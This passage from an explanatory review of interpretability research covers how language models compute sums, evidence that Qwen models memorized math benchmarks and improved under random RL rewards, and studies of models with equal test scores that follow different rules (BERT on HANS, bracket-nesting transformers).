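The choice of models cannot explain the differences, because the heuristics study and the helix study both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same mechanism at different levels. For example, a neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5 follows a wave with a period of 10, so a researcher can describe it as a last-digit heuristic or as a reading from one circle of the helix. The same holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock.

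The descriptions do not fully match. Some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, a pattern that waves cannot capture. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified algorithms, and that the Clock may be one of several methods.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they inserted the activations of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are separate, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B,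 the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The researchers conclude that models do more than apply heuristics. But the swaps often failed, even though they used only sums without carries, where the digits are independent.

Researchers still dispute whether the parts amount to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues see an unordered combination of memorized rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see a procedure with steps. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the two views as complementary and a unified explanation as still missing. None of these experiments could show that a model has a general algorithm, because they used numbers of at most about three digits. GPT-J even represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. The evidence supports the more limited claim that the models compute short sums from reusable parts rather than looking up whole answers.

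### Errors of ten

If a model combines a reliable last digit with an uncertain estimate of the answer's size, its mistakes should often be off by exactly ten. Among GPT-J's wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

A forgotten carry would also make an answer ten too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore checked whether these errors were more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, and found no significant difference. They then found that the scores for all possible answers rose and fell with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also scored well. Smaller numbers also generally scored higher, which explains why answers were more often too low than too high.

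Knowing the mechanism helps explain the kind of error here, but not which sums will go wrong. A tester could also have found the pattern by subtracting the right answers from the model's answers. The internal analysis adds a reason to reject the explanation that the model failed to carry a digit, although the test behind that reason also used only inputs and outputs.

### Carries from beyond the next digit

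With longer numbers, a model has to write the answer in several tokens, starting from the left. Carries move from right to left, so the first digit can depend on digits the model writes later. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the answer begins with 4 rather than 3 only because 7 + 5 in the units produces a carry.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, trained probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. At the moment when these models wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, the probes could read the second digit fairly well, but they identified the third less than 24% of the time. The researchers proposed that the models use a heuristic that takes only the next column into account. If the digits in that column add up to t, the carry must be one of

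⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + c)/10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and c is the largest carry that can arrive from further right. With two numbers, c is 1. For 147 + 293, t is 13 and both expressions give 1, so the carry is certain. For 147 + 255, t is 9 and they give 0 and 1, so the heuristic has to guess.

With four numbers, c is 3 and more totals are ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for instance, the tens digits add up to 28, and the carry could be 2 or 3. The researchers calculated that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 87.8% with four. For two numbers, Gemma scored 97.1% to 98.0% and Mistral 94.6% to 97.5%, depending on whether the prompt included a worked example. Both models' accuracy also declined roughly as predicted with more numbers to add.

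This close match is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation treats every column total as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up in one pair out of ten, rather than the one in 19 that the calculation assumes. The heuristic should then be right about 95% of the time with two numbers and 85% with four. Gemma did better than that with two numbers, so it probably had some information about the units.

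The researchers got better evidence by testing the models on five hand-picked sets of 100 sums that differed only in their carries. The models had trouble with the first digit of the answer in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9, whether a carry arrived from the units (246 + 155) or not (256 + 142). They did well on the other three sets, which included ordinary carries.

Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token, so the researchers gave it six-digit numbers. It handled 111,721 + 111,435 well, where the carry into the thousands comes directly from the hundreds. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the carry starts in the tens.

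Here an internal measurement led to a prediction about where errors would occur, and new behavioral tests largely confirmed it. A random sample of two-number sums would have hidden the weakness because accuracy on it would have been high. But a tester who knew only that models write from left to right could have thought of the same test. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered without writing out any steps. The researchers did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

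In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that the model relies on a noisy measurement rather than a guess. They studied Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates a continuous *carry potential*, which includes every column to the right but gives each a tenth of the weight of the one before. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. When the potential is close to a whole number, a little noise can push it across, so errors should be most common there, and Wen and colleagues observed this pattern.

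Both accounts predict that 147 + 255 is hard, since its tens digits add up to 9 and its potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. They differ on 140 + 250 and 149 + 250, where the tens digits also add up to 9. A model using the one-digit heuristic would have to guess in both cases, but the noise account predicts fewer errors on the first, because its potential is 0.90 rather than 0.99. Comparing such pairs in a single model would show which account is better, without access to the model's activations.

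Wen and colleagues also found that probes could read from the same activation both the true digit and the wrong digit that the model was about to write. They checked whether the model's digit was consistent with the decoded column total and carry potential. This let them detect and correct many errors as the model wrote its answer, which they could not have done with a list of hard sums alone.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

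A heuristic that depends on the notation "226 − 68 =" would be of little use in a word problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they used attribution patching to select candidate neurons and activation patching to rank them, then kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

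In the later layers, these shared neurons were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction. When the shared neurons were drawn from the 100 to 500 top-ranked neurons in each layer, the model kept nearly all of its performance after the researchers replaced the activations of all other neurons in those later layers with averages. Disabling only the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

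The models' accuracy nevertheless varied widely between formats. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of a set of multiplications when they were written as code, 75.4% when they were written in symbols and 65.3% when they were written as word problems. Naganna and colleagues therefore collected calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

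The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from different circuits. The experiment supports part of this by showing that the later layers read these neurons in the same way in each format. But the copied activations come from layers where the successful run was already producing the right answer, so the transfer may have supplied the answer without repairing the calculation. The original fault could lie earlier, for example in attention heads that passed on the wrong numbers.

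The neurons' roles were also less stable than their importance. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, although the overlap between families was well above chance. The rate was highest for addition (53.9%) and lowest for multiplication (20.1%). Overlap between the circuits for numeric and verbal arithmetic might still help predict errors, but this experiment could not test that because it started from known failures.

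## Language models that recall benchmark answers while appearing to reason

A model could easily store the answers to a mathematics benchmark of a few hundred problems, though it can't store every possible sum. If the problems and their answers were in its training data, it could write out a plausible solution and still take the final answer from memory. In 2025 researchers began to suspect this of Alibaba's Qwen models, which improved on mathematics benchmarks even after training that gave no information about which answers were right.

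### Gains from random rewards

Many developers improve a model's mathematical ability with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program rewards those with the right final answer, and training makes similar solutions more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

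| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Solutions picked by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards had little effect on the Llama and OLMo 2 models tested, or made them worse. The effect also depended on the test. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school contest. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

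Rewards assigned by coin toss cannot favor right answers, but they can strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. The training algorithm, GRPO, limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of a token, for example to 20% either way. Within that band, random rewards and penalties cancel out on average. Above the band, only penalties still have an effect, and they push the probability back down. Below it, only rewards do, and they push the probability back up. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never rise above the band, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, so it never gets the downward push but can still get the upward one.

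Shao and colleagues thought the extra training strengthened the model's habit of reasoning in Python rather than its memory of answers. Before that training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin every solution by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without the extra training. At least part of the gain from the extra training could therefore come from a better choice of method.

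### Completing a truncated question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that models were recalling benchmark answers rather than reasoning. They cut benchmark problems short and had models complete them. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B generated the rest of the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it correctly. Given the same opening, Llama3.1-8B generated a different question.

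The table shows how often each model reproduced the remaining 40% of a problem word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

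Given the same truncated MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama3.1-8B 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a missing half-sentence, so these results are very strong evidence that Qwen's training text included much of MATH-500. They do not show that Qwen relies on memory when it is given the whole question, since it may also be able to solve problems it has memorized.

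To find out whether the leak explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They combined whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes in five or ten steps, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of each length and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers had long decimals, they gave partial credit for near misses:

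reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one, and the second fraction has a tiny constant in its denominator to avoid division by zero. With this reward, the model improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Giving higher rewards to worse answers quickly ruined performance.

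Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, meaning test items in the training data, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. But long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more ways than being new, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other. Prompt formatting also inflated the original gain. Before the additional training, the model did much worse when the experimenters wrapped each question in Qwen's official chat format, and much of the apparent improvement only returned it to the level it had already reached without that format.

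### Random rewards without leaked answers

Later experiments make it harder to treat a gain from random rewards as a sign of stored answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, obtained such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. They calculate that the limit on updates has too small an effect to teach a model anything directly. In their account, random rewards reinforce fewer wrong solutions when a model is usually right, so they do less damage and are more likely to improve it. Like the earlier studies, theirs relied mostly on MATH-500.

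Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated word problems and two saved copies of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to add more specialized training data. Both copies then trained on the same solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of solutions. On solutions written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Results varied widely between runs. On solutions written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

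In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. A meaningless question has no answer to recall, so the training must have made some general behavior more common.

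*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates. The evidence for the leak is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many of the 21.4 points came from it.

### The layers that retrieve an answer

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the retrieval mechanism in a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times. They chose MATH-500 and MinervaMath as contaminated benchmarks and LiveMathBench as a clean one.

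Yan and colleagues used activation patching, copying activations from the trained model into the original one. Patching the MLP layers restored more of the accuracy than patching the attention heads. The effect stayed high up to layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In a MATH-500 problem with the answer 4, the logit lens showed an early signal at layer 19 and a strong push toward "4" at layer 23. In another attempt at the same problem, the model answered 3, but layers 23 to 25 still pushed toward 4. Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal. Patching alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, because it also worked well in earlier layers.

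The more direct causal test was to restore the original weights in selected layers, undoing their training. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Neuron layers restored | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| 21 and 22 | 92% | 78% |
| 18 to 20 | 86% | 72% |
| Original model, for comparison | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 to their original weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. It hardly affected the stable questions in these benchmarks, and accuracy on the comparable LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70%. These layers therefore contribute to the gain but do not account for all of it. They also were not enough to produce it alone, since the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, lower than the original model, when only layers 18 to 22 kept their new weights.

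The original model scored 78% on these MATH-500 questions, which is puzzling because the researchers had selected questions it got wrong. Its answers must have varied considerably with the prompt or the sampling. Some of the questions labeled as leaked may simply have been ones the model usually answered correctly, however it reached the answers.

Scaling individual neurons had smaller effects. At layer 18, turning down ten selected neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. But the selection favored neurons whose output weights pointed to the right answer, so amplifying them could have produced that answer whether or not the model had memorized it. Accuracy also changed by several points when the researchers scaled neurons in layers that play no part in their explanation.

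The researchers then intervened more selectively, halving the activations of 50 neurons only when a probe at layer 19 gave a question an unusually high score for signs of a leak. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly learned to answer, and the intervention made the model fail on 19 of the 128. The model still answered the other 109, so suppressing the proposed mechanism did not remove most of the improvement. The probe flagged none of 230 questions from three newer benchmarks and 3 of 100 from a fourth. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but it can't show that the neurons are irrelevant to reasoning, because the researchers suppressed them on only three of those questions.

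MinervaMath is the only benchmark where this internal analysis may have detected contamination that a behavioral test missed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed almost none of its truncated problems, managing only 2.9% even with 80% of the text, close to Llama's 2.2%. Yet restoring layers 18 to 20 had a large effect on this benchmark. The model could have stored answers without the exact wording of the questions, but the layers could equally have learned a useful format or method. It is unclear which explanation is right without a record of the training data. Qwen3-8B had the opposite mismatch. It completed truncated problems but showed no comparable peak in the patching test.

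### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal that would not depend on one benchmark. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. They recorded the activation h at the end of each question and subtracted the average for questions that mostly call for recall, such as the capital of a country, from the average for questions that call for reasoning, such as school word problems:

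r = average h on reasoning questions − average h on recall questions

Positions along this direction had rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral with another model's ratings of how much reasoning each question needs. The researchers then added a multiple of r to the activations while the model answered, tuning the amount for each task. This raised accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, from 24.2% to 33.5% in Llama 3 and from 29.2% to 44.7% in Gemma 2. Mistral improved only from 35.1% to 36.2% on the word problems of GSM8K and did not improve on a multilingual version.

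To look for contamination, Hong and colleagues compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites 100 GSM8K problems with 50 sets of new values each. Suppressing the direction reduced accuracy more on the rewritten problems than on the originals, and slight suppression even improved accuracy on the originals a little. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory. The result is suggestive, but the rewritten problems may just be more sensitive to any disturbance. The test also relied on an existing behavioral method, changing the numbers in the problems.

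A more basic problem is that the direction separates two kinds of question, whereas detecting a recalled answer requires separating two ways of answering the same question. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the separation with 400 questions and a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. One direction ranked every reasoning question above every recall question. But a classifier given only the words of the questions ranked a random reasoning question above a random recall question 99% of the time, so the direction might reflect vocabulary or subject matter. Further training with reinforcement learning also changed the direction. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical, so an auditor would have to measure the direction again for each new version of the model.

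### Changed and unpublished problems

The behavioral evidence about Qwen came first. The weak results on AIME 2025 appeared in June 2025 and the completion test in July, about six months before Yan and colleagues published their circuit, and they used those findings to choose their benchmarks. The completion test was also much easier to run, since it needs only the benchmark and the model's text output, whereas the circuit analysis needed the weights of two versions of the model and a list of suspect questions. The curvature edit of Merullo and colleagues can affect recitation without such a list, but it also requires the weights. Analyzing the model's internals added a partial account of where retrieval happens.

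*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers pretrained separate models with different amounts of the MATH test set in their data. When they reworded the problems or replaced the numbers, accuracy fell to the level of uncontaminated models, regardless of model size or the amount of contamination. This showed that training on the test set had taught the models to recite the solutions and nothing more general.

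Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, although it stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story. It had evidently learned methods as well as particular answers. This is compatible with evidence that the model memorized the test, because a model can store answers and still be able to solve the problems without them.

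A model may need to do little more than complete a pattern to solve a new problem if it has practiced enough similar ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this *task contamination* and distinguishes it from leaked test items. Changing only the numbers in a familiar problem will not reveal it, so *MATH-Perturb* (2025) includes small edits that leave a problem looking much the same but make the original method fail. A model that still applies that method has learned a heuristic rather than memorized an answer.

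Newer behavioral tests detect leaks without changing the problem:

- *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares web searches with tests of six models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In science and engineering, the tests found signs of memorization in a share of questions about 38 percentage points higher than the searches did. One of the models did not show the usual word-for-word recall, and the paper warns that rewording questions may fail to expose such memorization.
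- *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asks models to reconstruct a missing wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so more often for older benchmarks than for newly generated ones.
- *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses output probabilities. Adding other examples from a benchmark to the prompt usually makes a model more confident on unseen items but less confident on memorized ones. The share of items on which confidence falls serves as the benchmark's contamination score. A tester needs the model's token probabilities for this, but not its weights.

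Testing models on unpublished problems is the simplest safeguard against recalled answers, though such problems take a lot of work to write and stay unseen only until someone releases them. The Qwen finding is limited to models with a few billion parameters and benchmarks that were already public when developers trained them. But *TheoPhysEval* (2026) reports that frontier models of 2026 also solve unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, whose answers they cannot have memorized.

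## Text models with equal test scores and different rules

The Qwen models had seen some of their test questions before. A test score can mislead even when every question is new, because two different rules may give the same answers on everything in the training and test data. The training examples then don't determine which rule a model learns, and the result can depend on accidents such as its random starting weights. To study this, researchers train many models in nearly the same way and compare them on inputs where the rules give different answers.

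### A test for word-overlap heuristics

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by handling the passive correctly, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The second method would wrongly predict entailment if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge".

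*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models for three heuristics of this type. For each heuristic, the table shows a sentence pair that the heuristic gets wrong. The table also shows how many training examples in MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, support or contradict each heuristic.

| The premise entails any hypothesis that is | Pair the heuristic gets wrong | Supporting | Contradicting |
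|---|---|---|---|
| made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the contradicting examples may do little to keep a model from learning the heuristics. In 133 of the 261 examples in the top row, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them by adding a heuristic about the word "not".

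The researchers used templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs. The heuristics give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models, including Google's BERT, scored well on MNLI and were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs that fit the heuristics. On the other half, where guessing would give 50%, they mostly scored below 10%. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, BERT got every pair wrong. The training data seem to be largely responsible for these failures, since BERT does well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects, and adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced them.

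### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of the model. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But their accuracy on the HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

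Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the weights of these copies contain information about the difference. They took two trained copies with weights θ_A and θ_B and built a series of mixtures between them:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α from 0 to 1

They measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss stays low all the way, a low-loss path joins the two copies. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the matching weighted average of the two copies' losses:

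barrier = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)] }

This measure can miss a rise in the middle of the path. Suppose the loss along the path goes 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends, even though it rises by 0.3 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any segment of the path, which is 0.3 here.

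When they grouped the 100 copies by convexity gap, two clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Copies | Average accuracy on MNLI | Average accuracy on HANS pairs that break the word-overlap heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The smaller cluster treats a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The larger one is more sensitive to syntax, but its average is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it has not learned the correct rule. Its copies also tended to do worse than those in the smaller cluster on pairs that break the grammatical-unit heuristic, probably because a model has to recognize grammatical units before it can over-rely on them. The two clusters therefore use different imperfect strategies, and neither strategy is a general algorithm.

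*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the match between the split by weights and the split by HANS scores when it calls them essentially equivalent. The clusters account for only some of the lowest HANS scores, and copies near the edge of the larger cluster behave a little more like those in the smaller one.

Ordinary accuracy also gave some information about which cluster a copy belonged to. The half-point gap on MNLI was small but consistent, and all 12 copies in the smaller cluster scored at least one standard deviation below the larger cluster's average. On HANS, they scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average.

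Comparing all 100 copies took 114 hours of GPU time, far more than running HANS on them would. Unlike HANS, the weight comparison uses only familiar sentence pairs, and it also works when the loss is measured on the training set. But a developer needs many copies to see the clusters, and would still need a test like HANS to find out what each cluster does. The method also did not produce clear clusters for RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining.

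### Counting brackets or nesting them

MNLI contains a few examples that contradict each heuristic, and no one can write down the full rule for entailment. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a task with two exact candidate rules that fit the training data equally well. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false.

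Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing brackets. For a string of n symbols, the two rules are:

- **Counting:** the label is true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting:** the label is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

Nesting is the usual rule for brackets in arithmetic, where no bracket may close before it has opened. The string "())(" separates the two rules:

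| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has two opening and two closing brackets, so it is true under the counting rule. By position 3, two brackets have closed but only one has opened, so the string is false under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues call such a position a *violation*.

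The training data contained no strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, such as "())(". Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())", and half satisfied neither, like "()))". The out-of-distribution (OOD) test consisted of 1,000 strings of the excluded kind. A model that checks nesting should score 100% on it, and a model that only counts should score 0%.

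The 270 models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Each combination had 15 runs with different random seeds. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings ranged from 0% to 100%. One-layer models never learned nesting. Two-layer models tended to learn it, and three-layer models varied the most.

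The models Li and colleagues studied form clusters, but many fall in between. Only 53% settled at an OOD accuracy below 20% or above 80%, and only three labeled every OOD string as nesting requires. Li and colleagues still describe rule-following as categorical, meaning that a model follows one rule or the other.

### Attention heads that mark violations

An attention head gives each earlier position a weight that determines how much information it brings from there. These models give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined the attention from that marker to every bracket. They looked for heads that separate the violations from the other positions. A head does this on a given string if every violation receives more attention than every other position, or if every violation receives less.

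Li and colleagues searched for heads that mark violations using only familiar strings. A string like "()))" has violations at positions 3 and 4, but a model does not need to find them to label it correctly, because one opening bracket and three closing ones already make it false. A head that marks the violations anyway does more than counting requires, which suggests that the model has learned about nesting. They called a head *hierarchical* if it separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

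Nearly all of these heads behaved in one of two ways:

- A *violation-detecting* head always gives the violations more attention.
- A *sign-matching* head gives the violations more attention only if the last position is itself a violation. Otherwise it favors the other positions.

Both heads would attend to positions 3 and 4 of "()))". On "())(((", the violation-detecting head would attend to position 3 and the sign-matching head to all the others. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

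Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the OOD test, but 32% of the models that scored above 50% had no such head. Part of the head's success as a predictor comes from the mix of models. For example, all the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned nesting, so any prediction of nesting for that group would have been right.

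For a stricter test, Li and colleagues fitted their predictors on some models and applied them to others. They compared the hierarchical heads with two classifiers, one that used general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight, and one that used only the training settings. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a random nesting model higher than a random non-nesting one. Guessing would give 0.5.

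| Evidence used | New models, random split | New models from an unseen training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random split, knowing how a model was trained was more useful than looking inside it. This version of the test is easier because it includes one-layer models, which never learn the nesting rule and never have hierarchical heads.

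The comparison in the right-hand column is lopsided in favor of internal analysis. Each unseen setting was a group of 30 models with the same depth and weight decay. The settings-based classifier could therefore distinguish them only by width, which had no significant effect, so it was almost bound to fail. The column does show that attention on familiar strings can separate models that share the main training settings and have nearly the same test score. The study did not try a behavioral predictor, such as the models' confidence on familiar strings.

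### From brackets to English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions, a standard task in research on how people and networks learn grammar. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

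The training questions fit both rules, but other training data can favor one of them. The training procedure for these models comes from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) and also teaches them to copy statements unchanged. When the copied statements all had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above, the models strongly favored the main-clause rule. Without any such statements, none of 50 training runs produced a model that learned that rule.

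Qin and colleagues varied the number of grammatical structures among the copied statements and found that this determined whether a model learned a rule at all. With fewer than five structures, the models applied the main-clause rule to the structures they had seen and failed on others, which is closer to a lookup table of sentence patterns. With 50 or more, they reliably followed the rule on new structures too. With numbers in between, OOD accuracy often swung up and down during training while ordinary test accuracy stayed perfect. Stopping such a run a little earlier or later could have produced a model that followed a different rule.

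In the 79 question-forming models, Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three of six layers that, just before the question begins, attend to the main-clause auxiliary. A head qualified if it gave this word more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of those mostly used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The reported figures imply that only about 8 of the other 20 models did. Predicting the main-clause rule for all 79 models would have been right about 67% of the time.

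These heads are harder to interpret than those in the bracket models. In every familiar sentence, the main-clause auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would also meet the definition. The neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation example was ambiguous in the same way. The bracket heads don't have this problem because violations occur in familiar strings and counting does not require marking them.

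### A leftover first-symbol rule

Most one-layer bracket models learned to count, but 18 formed a separate cluster with nearly identical answers on the out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. These 18 labeled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. Their OOD accuracy was about 55%, because about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket.

Li and colleagues say that the models apply this heuristic only to unfamiliar strings. On familiar strings, the heuristic would be about 75% accurate, because it would get all the true strings right but only half the false ones. These models scored at least 99%. No test on familiar strings would have distinguished them from models that count.

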